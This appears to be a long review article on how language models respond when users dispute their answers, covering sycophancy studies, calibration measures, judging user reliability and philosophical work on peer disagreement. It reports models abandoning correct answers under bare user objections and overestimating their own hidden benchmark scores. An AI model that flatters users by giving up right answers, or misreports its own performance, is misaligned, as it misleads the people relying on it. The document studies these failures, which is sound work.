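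Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged 14 models on their first answers in 2,310 scenarios each. Overall, the models kept their claim in 65% of replies. A small DeepSeek model abandoned its claim in 40% of cases and GPT-5.2 in only 0.8%, so GPT-4o's readiness to switch is not typical of OpenAI's later models. However, the challenges came without a stated accuracy and the analysis didn't account for whether the first answer was right, so we can't tell from these rates which models gave way too often. A reply's wording is also a poor guide to whether the model has conceded, since a third of the replies contained an apology and 59% of those kept the original claim.

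### Separating the user from the opinion

The adviser in these experiments was another model. An opinion may have an additional effect when it comes from the user, and *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate that effect. It asked models how likely an outcome was, for example in a negotiation, using three versions of the same prompt. The first contained only the evidence, the second added that a named person believed the outcome would occur, and the third replaced that person with "I". The change in the model's probability from the first version to the second measures the effect of hearing an opinion, and the change from the second to the third measures the additional effect of the opinion being the user's.

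The user's share of the shift, in log-odds, was 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, 0.62 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A shift of 1.16 raises a probability from 50% to 76%, while 0.07 raises it to less than 52%. For comparison, an objection from a user who is right 70% of the time warrants a shift of 0.85. GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.32 for the named person and only a further 0.08 for the user, so most of its apparent deference to the user was a response to hearing any opinion. Counting the remainder as sycophancy assumes that the user is no better informed than the named person, which is fair here because the prompts describe neither.

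Atwell and colleagues also tested whether the user's opinion moved models closer to or further from Bayes' rule. They asked each model for its prior probability of the outcome and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurred and if it didn't, then calculated what the model should have concluded from those figures. When a model had reacted too weakly to the evidence, the user's opinion sometimes reduced the error by pushing the model in the right direction. When a model had already reacted too strongly, a further push that way could only increase the error, so this half of the result is true by definition.

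They also corrected the models' calibration by multiplying a model's initial and later odds by the same factor, which leaves the shift between them unchanged in log-odds. Claude Haiku 4.5's shift towards the user was 0.07 both before and after the correction. An assistant that overreacts to objections will therefore still overreact after its developers calibrate its starting confidence this way.

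Training had a more ambiguous effect. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most Bayesian answers, and the additional shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift for a named person rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model had partly learned to defer to everyone.

### "You are wrong" without another answer

A challenge often combines a rejection of the assistant's answer with a proposed alternative. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the two. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, of which 119 of its answers were right. Tran then returned to the same first answers with different follow-up messages:

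| Follow-up | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57% |
| Says the answer is right | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| Says only that it is wrong | 12 | 71 | 30% |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83% |
| Rejects, and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Rejects, and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

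Tran concludes that the model changes its answer in response to the alternative a user proposes, not the user's rejection of the original. This fits the model's corrections of wrong answers, which depend almost entirely on whether the message contains the right answer. It fits the loss of right answers less well, because a bare "I think that's wrong" led the model to abandon 60% of its right answers and correct only 15% of its wrong ones. On an open question, such a message might well justify lower confidence, but it doesn't identify a better answer, and the original may still be the most likely one.

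Across the other models and datasets Tran tested, stating the right answer also corrected at least four times as many mistakes as asking again or agreeing. The models were open, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and most of the analyses were exploratory. Both hypotheses Tran registered at the start failed. One was that confidence would rise under misleading pressure, but it fell.

The more awkward finding for anyone who wants to use a model's confidence is that different measures of it moved in different directions. When the user merely asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its stated confidence fell by 0.10, while the probability it gave to the words of its answer rose by 0.14. Its stated confidence fell by the same 0.10 when the user told it that it was right. (That fall was peculiar to this model, and Phi-4's stated confidence rose.) Tran also used P(True), which asks the model whether its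 answer is true and takes the probability of "true" as the confidence. After a rejection with a wrong alternative, the three measures changed as follows:

| Measure | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

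Whether calibration survives a challenge therefore depends on the measure used. The apparent improvement in stated confidence is misleading because the model was badly underconfident both times. Its stated confidence averaged 28% when accuracy was 59% and 10% when accuracy was 44%. P(True) held up best, but the test covered only one small model and 195 questions. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports a similar problem in Llama 3.1 8B, whose calibration became much worse after persuasive messages and whose confidence sometimes rose as its answer went from right to wrong.

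If a user keeps pressing, a model's stated confidence can fall for several rounds before its answer changes. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026), models rated their confidence from 0 to 5 while facing repeated persuasion. Among those that eventually changed their answer, confidence started at 4.2 on average and fell each round until they did. Models with lower initial confidence tended to change their answers sooner, which is reasonable, but repeating a claim doesn't make it more likely to be true.

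### Longer conversations without a challenge

A model's confidence might also change simply because the conversation continues. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 questions and followed each with four neutral requests such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" On factual questions, no model's average confidence changed between the first and fifth turns. On open-ended questions, Claude's fell by 9.4 percentage points and GPT-5.2's rose by 2.6, while Gemini's hardly changed.

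This suggests that in factual disputes the objection matters more than the length of the conversation. But the evidence is thin. Each model got only five questions of each kind, and confidence on the factual questions was so close to 100% that it had little room to rise.

Harshavardhan also reports that repeating a question in fresh conversations improved calibration. Gemini's expected calibration error fell from 0.327 on the first attempt to 0.005 on the second. A model carries nothing over from one fresh conversation to the next, so the first attempt can't have improved the second. The fall more likely comes from noisy scoring of a few open-ended questions, some of which have no single right answer.

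### How much models differ

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) compares 18 models by how closely their expressed support for a claim follows the user's apparent belief in it. The study used 32 prompts for each of 349 claims, with the user sounding anywhere from sceptical to convinced. Other language models then estimated the probability that each prompt and each reply expressed for the claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds on the prompt's log-odds.

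Among the leading models, scores in conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A user who goes from undecided to 90% sure moves by 2.20 in log-odds. A model with a score of 28 moves by about 0.62 on average in response, enough to take a reply from 50% to 65% support for the user's claim. Every model deferred more when the user assigned a task that presupposed the claim instead of discussing it. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19, and the highest score among the leading models was 70.

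A model should not score zero in every dispute. If a user's credence is calibrated and rests on independent evidence, the product rule adds its log-odds in full, which corresponds to a score of 100. Botas and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing claims on which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and by removing prompts that contained new evidence. A low score therefore shows that a model resists uninformed opinion, but not that it would listen to a user with new evidence, such as the resident beside river B.

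The ranking of the models is also more reliable than their scores. Two language models wrote the prompts, and in conversation every model scored between 8 and 22 points higher on prompts from one than on prompts from the other. The test doesn't include a challenge to an earlier answer, so a model's attachment to its own answer can't affect the results.

### Counting the challenge twice

If a developer asks for the assistant's confidence after the objection and puts that figure into the disagreement formula, the objection counts twice. In the river case, where the correct result is 0.79, the outcome depends on how the model reacted:

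| Model's own reaction | Confidence after the challenge | Result if the formula uses it as p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Correct | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Twice the correct shift in log-odds | 0.62 | 0.41 |

The procedure gives the right result only for a model whose confidence did not change when the user disagreed. A model that had already lowered its confidence by the right amount ends up with too little, and one that had lowered it too far abandons an answer it should have kept.

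Developers cannot correct for a challenge by adding a fixed amount back to the model's confidence, because the size of the shift depends on the model, on how the user phrases the objection and on how one measures confidence. The shift may also combine a rise from seeing the earlier answer with a fall from the contradiction. Asking the model how confident it was before the user objected is not much better, because it will answer with the objection already in its context. Similarly, people who learn how a decision turned out tend to reinterpret how strong the evidence looked beforehand, as *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) notes.

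A developer could instead use the model's confidence after the challenge as the final credence, without applying the formula. That avoids double counting, but it relies on the model to update correctly, and none of the models whose confidence Kumaran and colleagues measured did so. Recalibrating that confidence on a record of challenged answers would help if future users resemble the ones in the record.

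### Estimates taken before the challenge

The simplest safeguard is to record the assistant's confidence when it first answers. Output probabilities suit this because reading them adds nothing to the conversation. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that they also track whether an answer is right, whereas stated confidence is a better guide to whether the model is ready to commit to it. Asking the model to rate its confidence may also make it easier to persuade later. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, models that had to give confidence scores with their answers resisted persuasion less well in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. But output probabilities also have a weakness when the model reasons before answering, so neither measure is safe for every assistant.

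If nobody recorded the model's confidence before the challenge, the developer can put the original question to a fresh copy without showing it the dispute. *Thinking-in-Bets* describes an existing method of this kind, Self-Blinding, in which a fresh copy evaluates a decision before receiving context that might bias it. The prompt shouldn't even mention that someone else has an opinion. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o was underconfident by 15 points even when the prompt hid its own answer and blanked out the adviser's, so it contained no opinion.

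The copy also needs to judge the answer that the user disputed. The copy may be too confident in that answer if the prompt presents it as the copy's own, and may defer to it if the prompt presents it as the user's view. Attributing it to an unnamed third party is probably the best compromise, since models' attachment to their first answer disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues attributed that answer to another model.

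A fresh copy of a model will usually repeat the original's mistakes. Tran took 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly twice and asked them again in new conversations. The model got none right. In a preregistered repeat with 230 such errors, it corrected about 5%. When given the right answer, it corrected at least three quarters of the errors in both sets. A second opinion from the same model is therefore weak evidence against the user, even if it firmly supports the first answer. The copy's confidence can still be used as p if its developers know how often it is right at that level of confidence. The user's answer then enters the calculation once, through u.

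If the user has given a reason, some of the fall in the model's confidence may be a proper response to it, and the confidence of a copy given only the question will not reflect that reason. The developer can give the copy the reason without saying that anyone disagrees, as Atwell and colleagues did when they presented evidence without an opinion.

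## How well language models judge the user's reliability

The disagreement formula requires u, the chance that the user is right, and the examples so far have given its value. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with advisers, the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy. An assistant has no such figure for a real user, so it has to infer one.

### What the assistant has to go on

In the river case, the user's wording might help the assistant judge how reliable they are. Someone who writes "B is longer if you measure from its furthest source" has probably thought about how people measure rivers. The user might also say how sure they are, or claim to be a hydrologist, which the assistant usually can't check. They may have caught or made a mistake earlier in the conversation, and some assistants store notes from previous conversations.

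The topic is often more informative than any of these. Users usually know their own circumstances better than the assistant does, such as which medicines they take or what an error message on their screen says. On such matters u is close to 1, and the assistant should normally give way at once. This advantage doesn't extend to every conclusion the user draws, since a patient who knows where it hurts may still be wrong about the cause.

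An assistant can misjudge a user's stated confidence because language models interpret some probability words differently from people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models to turn words such as "unlikely" into percentages. The models ranked the words in the same order as people and agreed with them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". But they read "possible" as about 51%, while people put it at about 37%. This difference would rarely decide a dispute. If the assistant is 90% confident in A and the user says B is possible, the product rule puts the assistant's confidence in A at 90% using the models' reading and 94% using the human one.

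It matters more how often people who sound certain are right. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 open models that four other models disagreed with them. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the models gave up 22.8% of their right answers when the others stated a wrong answer plainly, and 18.6% when the others stated it with great certainty. When the others gave a one-line reason, the figure was 24.9%. So these models seem to discount assertive language, which would be sensible if assertive sources were less reliable. The experiment can't show whether they are, because the researchers scripted the other models' answers.

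### Reliability on a particular question

Even a good estimate of someone's general ability can be wrong for a particular subject. Suppose a programmer is right 95% of the time about software and 55% of the time about medicine, and talks about each equally often. An assistant that is 85% confident in its answer and uses the programmer's 75% average will have a credence of 0.65 in that answer after a disagreement on either subject, so it will keep it. If it used the separate figures, its credence would be 0.23 about software, where it should give way, and 0.82 about medicine.

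Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, tested whether a model can judge a user's expertise from a single question. GPT-4o read questions from two exam collections, MMLU-Pro and ARC-MCAS, and for each one placed the asker at one of five levels, from novice to expert, or answered "unknown". The test had no real askers with known expertise, so Cao and Huang measured how consistent the model's answers were over five runs. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement between runs is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete.

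| Method | Kappa, MMLU-Pro | "Unknown" | Kappa, ARC-MCAS | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | 0.41 | 28% | 0.31 | 83% |
| Reason step by step first | 0.28 | 26% | 0.70 | 90% |
| Take a majority vote of several attempts | 0.85 | 32% | 0.75 | 87% |
| ExpertPrompting, an earlier method | 0.36 | 26% | 0.72 | 94% |

The low scores show that the estimates are unreliable. Even a high score doesn't show that an estimate is correct, since a rule that called every user a novice would also be perfectly stable. A majority vote hides disagreement between attempts whether or not the majority is right. The other high scores on ARC-MCAS come mostly from the model repeatedly answering "unknown".

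Technical language can also mislead the model, because anyone can copy a question full of jargon from the web. Users can copy objections too. Someone who pastes an expert's correction may know nothing about the subject, but the correction is as reliable as the expert who wrote it. The assistant should then estimate the source's reliability rather than the user's.

In a later test, where each user had a known level, GPT-4o identified the level from the question alone 16% of the time on MMLU-Pro and 20% on ARC-MCAS, no better than the 20% expected from random guessing among five levels. This isn't surprising, since a novice and an expert can ask the same question.

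Cao and Huang's own system, PASSING, questions users before judging their level. It asked simulated users an average of 1.2 questions and identified the right level for 77% of them on MMLU-Pro and 87% on ARC-MCAS. With human participants, it was right for 69% and 77%. But the participants were acting out a level the researchers had assigned, using a list of the concepts someone at that level should know. Real users may be harder to judge, especially those who wrongly think they understand a subject.

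Cao and Huang want to match explanations to the user's knowledge, and a level of expertise such as "proficient" may be precise enough for that. To turn that level into a value for u and settle a dispute, the assistant would also have to know how often proficient users are right about similar questions.

### Sources with a stated accuracy

Even if an assistant knew how reliable a source was, it would still have to use that information properly. Shapira and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took MMLU-Pro questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible. The sentence attributed the endorsement to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources or a lookup tool. In a separate test, the endorsement came from a source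 that the prompt described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time.

The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. They also followed credible sources far more often than they followed users, and they followed users somewhat more often than an acquaintance. When a user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Telling the models that the user would see the reply, rather than only a private grader, made little difference, so a wish to please the user can't explain much of the deference.

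These results show that the models adjust to reliability in the right direction, but not that they adjust by the right amount. A model can even be right to adopt a wrong answer if the source is reliable enough. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model assigns a probability of 90% to its own answer and 2% to the one a source suggests. If the source is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, it is 81 times as likely to name an option when that option is right as when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the suggested answer should rise to 62% and the model's own should fall to 35%. If the source is right only half the time, the ratio is 9, and the model's own answer should fall only to 78%.

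Shapira and colleagues treat Bayes' rule as an ideal but don't calculate how far each model should have moved. Some caution is reasonable, because older models overreacted to opposing advice even when given the adviser's accuracy.

Another weakness is that the models rely on how the prompt describes a source. When the user merely said that a wrong answer came from a lookup tool, most models accepted the answer nearly as often as when the tool itself returned it. They would therefore defer to a user who is mistaken or lying about the tool's output almost as much as to a real result.

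Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted suggestions from users and from trustworthy sources. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the users' suggestions and 27% of the trustworthy sources', while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 therefore adopted fewer of the users' suggestions but distinguished less between the sources, with a gap of 6 percentage points compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. The adoption rates don't show which model was more accurate, because half of the suggestions were correct, and a model that always followed them would get as many answers right as one that never did.

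The difference between the two models might only mean that Opus holds its first answers more firmly. To rule this out, Shapira and colleagues also changed how deferential each model was. They used system prompts that discouraged sycophancy and mentioned only the user, and for two open models they also adjusted internal activity directly. As the models adopted users' suggestions less often, they also adopted suggestions from trustworthy sources less often. The two declines had a correlation of 0.87 for the four leading models and 0.90 for the open ones.

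They then looked for the cause inside the two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Out of billions of weights in each model, they found 1,000 that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models deferred less to users and kept most of their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts and reference works, even when their own answer was wrong. Selecting weights that supported deference to reliable sources, without using any examples of sycophancy, found about a third of the same weights. Repeating the original selection with different examples found 70–85% of the original weights, so the two behaviours depend on overlapping but not identical sets of weights.

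### Resistance and receptivity

Hussain and Nielbo reached a similar conclusion with a separate score for each kind of success. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps when other models all give a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the others all give the right one. They tested five instructions meant to stop models from giving in to the group, and also asked models to reason step by step before answering. The table shows some of the changes on MMLU, in percentage points:

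| Instruction | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection, an earlier method | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reasoning, all subjects | +2.6 | +2.2 |
| Reasoning, subjects where one can work out the answer | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Reasoning, subjects that depend on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |

Hussain and Nielbo wrote an instruction called Anchored Reconsideration to avoid the trade-off between resistance and receptivity. It tells the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it can name, but the model still lost about two points of receptivity for each point of resistance it gained. On all three of their question sets, the results for the five instructions and for no instruction lie close to a straight line when the two scores are plotted against each other, with R² between 0.80 and 0.90.

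This may be because such an instruction has the same effect as lowering u for everyone in the disagreement formula, so the model gives less weight to every objection. In this experiment, right and wrong groups looked identical in the prompt, so the model couldn't lower u only for the wrong ones. Reasoning helped on subjects like mathematics because it gave the models new evidence about the answer, but it didn't supply facts they had never learned.

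This result may not carry over to users, because a scripted group of four models puts more pressure on a model than one person does. Hussain and Nielbo also separated the two kinds of subject only after seeing the pattern across question sets, but a rater who knew nothing about the study later sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

Training can work better than instructions. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained three open models on simulated debates to hold firm in some cases and give way in others. The models' average accuracy on a balanced test rose from 48.9% to 63.9%. Models trained only to resist persuasion also rejected good corrections. The models trained to do both switched when they gave the proposed answer a higher probability than their own, and the other party's apparent confidence mattered much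 less. So the training improved how they compared answers, not how they judged speakers. This wouldn't help with the resident beside river B, who may know something that makes an improbable answer correct.

### Learning from past interactions

A record of a speaker's past answers gives the assistant information about the speaker that the present dispute can't. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use such records. The speakers were other models, and the tested model saw their answers to several earlier questions.

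Zhou and colleagues began with two small models and two sources, one that had always been right and one that had always been wrong. After training, the models answered more accurately with the sources' help. The researchers then swapped the sources, so that the one with the good record gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. But when the sources also explained their reasoning, accuracy changed by no more than about five percentage points, so the models had relied mostly on the current explanations rather than the record.

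Epistemic Context Learning prevents this by splitting the task into two stages. In the first, the model writes a profile of each source from past answers alone. In the second, it receives the profiles, the new question and the new answers, but not the past answers. Because the model writes the profiles first, a persuasive explanation of a new answer can't influence them.

In the hardest test, one source was always right and three gave wrong answers with plausible reasoning. These are the scores on MMLU-Pro for models with no extra training:

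| Model | Alone | With sources but no history | With profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B | 75.6% | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 87.8% | 98.9% |

Profiles improved scores by at most 4.5 points over having no history when the sources were four ordinary models all trying to answer correctly. The test had only 90 questions, each worth 1.1 points. But the profiles did influence the answers, since Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40 points when Zhou and colleagues swapped the good and bad sources. The drop also shows the risk of relying on a record, because a source that has always been right can still make a mistake.

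An assistant with a stored history could build a similar profile of its user, but estimating how reliable one person is would be harder than picking the best of four sources. The five earlier questions used in this test give only a rough estimate. If the user got four of them right, their long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 95%. The history as Zhou and colleagues define it also contains the sources' answers but not the correct ones, so the model has to judge who was right. It could therefore underrate a user who often knew things it didn't.

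### A table of past errors

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, use a person's track record to combine their answer with a model's probabilities for each option. They first calibrate the model's probabilities. They then make a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often the person gives each answer when each option is correct. For each option, they multiply the model's probability by how often the person gives the answer they gave when that option is correct, then rescale the results to sum to 1.

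Suppose the user and the assistant answer yes-or-no questions about whether rivers are more than 100 km long, and the user tends to say yes too often:

| Correct answer | User says yes | User says no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 10% |
| No | 40% | 60% |

The assistant is 90% confident that the answer is no, and the user says yes:

- no: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- yes: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

After rescaling, the assistant's credence in "no" is 0.80. If the assistant is instead 90% confident that the answer is yes and the user says no, the products are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for yes and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for no, so its credence in "yes" falls to 0.60. The user's "no" deserves more weight than their "yes" because this user seldom says no when the answer is yes. If both answers are equally common, the user is right 75% of the time, and the disagreement formula would give the assistant a credence of 0.75 in its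 own answer in both disputes. That formula is the special case in which the user makes both kinds of mistake equally often.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on image classification. In one example, a person labelled a picture of a bear as a dog. The model gave "bear" a probability of 86%. Calibration reduced this to 78%, and including the person's answer reduced it to 74%. On one set of distorted images, the person was wrong 9.99% of the time, the model 11.1% and the combination 6.62%. Although the model was less accurate than the person, adding it improved the result because the two made different mistakes.

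As few as ten labelled examples were enough to estimate the table well, because the estimate started from an assumption that the examples then adjusted. The assumption was that the person was about as accurate as the model had been on its training images. In the terms of the disagreement literature, this treats a stranger roughly as a peer until there is evidence to the contrary. That is a reasonable default for recognising animals, but a poor one for obscure facts about law or chemistry.

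The method has two limits for a conversational assistant. It works only when the same few answers recur, as "dog" and "bear" do, but users ask about thousands of different rivers. For open questions, the developers would have to go back to using a single accuracy figure for each topic. Like the disagreement formula, the method also assumes that the user and the assistant make errors independently, so it fails if they share a misconception.

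In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) later proved that the combination can preserve the model's calibration but not the person's. The table contains averages over many questions, so it loses what the person knows about when they are reliable. Suppose a doctor is right 95% of the time about her own patients and 65% about strangers, and sees equal numbers of each. In a table that doesn't separate the two groups, her accuracy is 80% for every patient. The combination also becomes less calibrated as the model approaches the best possible predictor, because the model's predictions and the person's are then no longer independent.

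Nalisnick and colleagues show that a system that hands each question to either the person or the AI must still know where each is better, and that it can't fully know this if the person relies on information the system can't observe. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that earlier theory by Steyvers and colleagues assumed that everyone's reliability was known. Uncertainty about reliability may be one reason experiments often fail to find that people and AI do better together than apart.

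### New users and population averages

The assistant has no profile or table for a new user, so the best it can do is use an average for similar people on similar questions. Developers could collect such averages by giving people and models the same questions, as *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did. On most of its question sets, including hard science questions and tests of reading, the AI was right and the person wrong much more often than the reverse. This would justify a low u for exam-like questions. But on a test of spotting hidden threats, people and the AI made almost entirely different mistakes. People noticed, for example, that a chatbot was steering a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address.

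Because informed users are more likely to object, an average from past objections on the same topic would be more accurate. But the assistant can't use an average to work out which users to believe. Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time on 1,000 questions with two options each. Half of the questions come from users who are right 90% of the time, and half from users who guess. Using the correct average of 70%, the assistant puts its chance of being right in a dispute at 0.63, so it always keeps its answer and is right in 240 of the 380 disputes. If it could tell the two groups apart, it would give way to the informed users, keep its answer against the others, and be right in 290. With only the average, its confidence is correct overall, but it gets 50 fewer answers right.

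The assistant could recover some of these by asking users how they know. The reply might reveal expertise, as in Cao and Huang's experiment, or include a source the assistant can check without judging the user's reliability.

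## Whether an assistant can trust its own comparison

Both inputs to the disagreement formula usually come from the assistant. In the river case, the assistant that answered A also estimates how often it is right about rivers and how far to trust a user who answers B. If it is bad at geography, it may also be bad at judging who is good at geography, so the comparison meant to settle the dispute may be unreliable.

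### Learning from disagreements alone

An assistant with a memory can't learn who is the better judge from past disagreements if its only evidence of who was right is its own opinion. Suppose it has disagreed with a user on twenty questions, nobody has looked up the answers, and on reflection it still thinks it was right in fifteen cases. Its notes would then list the user as wrong in three disputes out of four. If the assistant concluded that it was the better judge, it would make the same mistake as the person in Elga's story of the horse races, who decides she is the better judge just by comparing her verdicts with a friend's.

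The mistake is called bootstrapping, and Elga takes the idea from an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a reliable method can give people knowledge even if they don't know it is reliable. On that theory, someone with good colour vision could look at a series of red walls, conclude each time that the wall looks red and is red, and infer that their eyes work well, without ever checking the colours any other way.

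Elga applies the same argument to inferiority. Disagreements alone can't show that a peer is the better judge either, so it is just as wrong to give one's own verdict less weight than a peer's. This matters for an assistant whose training has made it concede most disputes. If it took each concession as a sign that the user was right, it would come to rate its users' judgment very highly, with no more evidence than the assistant that kept flattering notes about itself had for rating its own.

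### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

Elga's rule avoids this by using an estimate that doesn't depend on the disputed reasoning. In *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, Christensen (2016) shows why this independence seems necessary. In his example, Alison learns that exactly one of Karla and Kayla went to a party, and that either Kayla went or the twins Layla and Lola both did. She concludes that if Layla stayed away, so did Karla. Her friend Ben, who is at least as good at such puzzles, accepts both premises but doubts that the conclusion follows.

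Alison could go through her proof again, see that it is valid, and infer that Ben is wrong this time. Christensen calls this the Quick Argument. Its premises are true and its logic is sound, but it dismisses Ben by relying on the reasoning he questions, and it would work just as well if he had never made a mistake. The argument would be fine if Ben had not heard the premises and had doubted the conclusion only because such claims are true of one party in five, since Alison would then know something he didn't.

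The problem can also arise when no one disagrees. *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield 2015) discusses a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns that pilots at this altitude may be short of oxygen and get such calculations right only half the time. A cocky pilot might reply that there is enough fuel, so this calculation must be one of the correct ones. A language model does much the same if it responds to an objection by repeating its derivation and concluding that it was right. If the question is about the lengths of rivers, for example, measuring them on a map would be a better check, because the result doesn't depend on the original derivation.

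It is harder to say how much of its own reasoning an assistant should set aside. In Elga's reply to the problem of spinelessness, people set aside only the disputed question, so they can still hold an opponent's views on related questions against them. Suppose the assistant learned its river lengths from a single faulty table. If it sets aside only its reasoning about A and B, its estimate of the user will still depend on the table's other errors, and a user who has corrected several of them will look like someone who is usually wrong about rivers.

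### Reading one's own confidence like an instrument

White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether people should treat their own beliefs as a third party would, as readings from a more or less reliable instrument. If so, it seems that people shouldn't trust their own convictions over another person's unless they already have a reason to think they are more likely to be right.

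Christensen calls his version of this idea the Simple Thermometer Model. On this model, someone who gets evidence about their own reliability should set aside the reasoning behind their credence and ask how likely the claim is, given that they arrived at that credence. In his example, Carmen solves Alison's puzzle and then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that makes people get such puzzles wrong 20% of the time. Her credence in her answer should fall to about 0.8. The correction can also go upwards. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60%, but is planning a picnic and tends towards wishful thinking, she should raise her estimate.

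Christensen notes that one number can't capture this kind of reliability. A thermometer may read too high in the sun and too low in the cold, and a person may be overconfident only when hungry. For an assistant, the equivalent is a record of how often it is right at each confidence level on each kind of question. Applying Roush's rule, Re-Cal, also requires this record.

Schoenfield uses "calibrationism" for the view that a person's credence should equal their expected reliability, estimated independently of the reasoning in question. Conciliationism about peers follows from it, because someone who disagrees with a peer has an expected reliability of 50%. But she points out that the view is ambiguous. Suppose the assistant reads a travel guide that supports B, misunderstands it and answers A. It then learns that it interprets such guides correctly 60% of the time. Under J-calibrationism,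 it should have a credence of 0.6 in A, because that was its judgement, whereas under E-calibrationism it should have a credence of 0.6 in B, because the evidence supports B. Sliwa and Horowitz (2015), in *Respecting All The Evidence*, defend a principle of the second kind, which they call Evidential Calibration.

Schoenfield rejects both versions. She argues that J-calibrationism makes rationality too easy to achieve, because in a very wide range of cases anyone whose confidence matches their expected reliability counts as rational, however badly they have handled the evidence. She finds E-calibrationism unmotivated and some of its consequences puzzling.

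The choice between E-calibrationism and J-calibrationism makes no difference in a dispute with a peer, where both give each answer a credence of 0.5. In other disputes, an assistant can hardly follow E-calibrationism deliberately, because if it could tell that the guide supported B, it would have answered B. The objection to J-calibrationism still matters somewhat in practice, because calibration makes bad reasoning less misleading but doesn't improve it. An assistant that misreads 40% of travel guides and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its users would be better off with one that misread fewer guides.

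### Where the regress stops

If the assistant must estimate its reliability before trusting its answer, it seems it must also estimate the reliability of that estimate, and so on. More introspection can't end the regress, because every new estimate comes from the same model.

Developers can check an assistant's confidence without relying on its own judgment by asking it questions with known answers. Suppose it gives 400 answers with 90% confidence, and 336 of them (84%) match the answer key. The developers can also estimate the uncertainty in that figure without asking the assistant. With 400 answers, its long-run accuracy at that confidence level is probably between 80% and 88%.

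But this range covers only sampling error. Using 84% in the river dispute also assumes that the question resembles the 400 in the record. If the assistant judges that resemblance itself, its judgment needs checking too, and the regress starts again. The assumption can easily fail. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as confident about financial documents as about charts, but it was much less accurate on the documents.

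Models also seem to underestimate this problem. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, scores AI agents on development cases and on hidden ones. After each run, the agent's own model read the log and forecast both scores. Its prompt pointed out the difference between the two sets. Every model's average forecast of its hidden score was too high, by between 13 points for Beam 1.0 and 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. Where the hidden cases differed from the development ones by design, the forecast gap between the two scores was only 27% of the actual gap.

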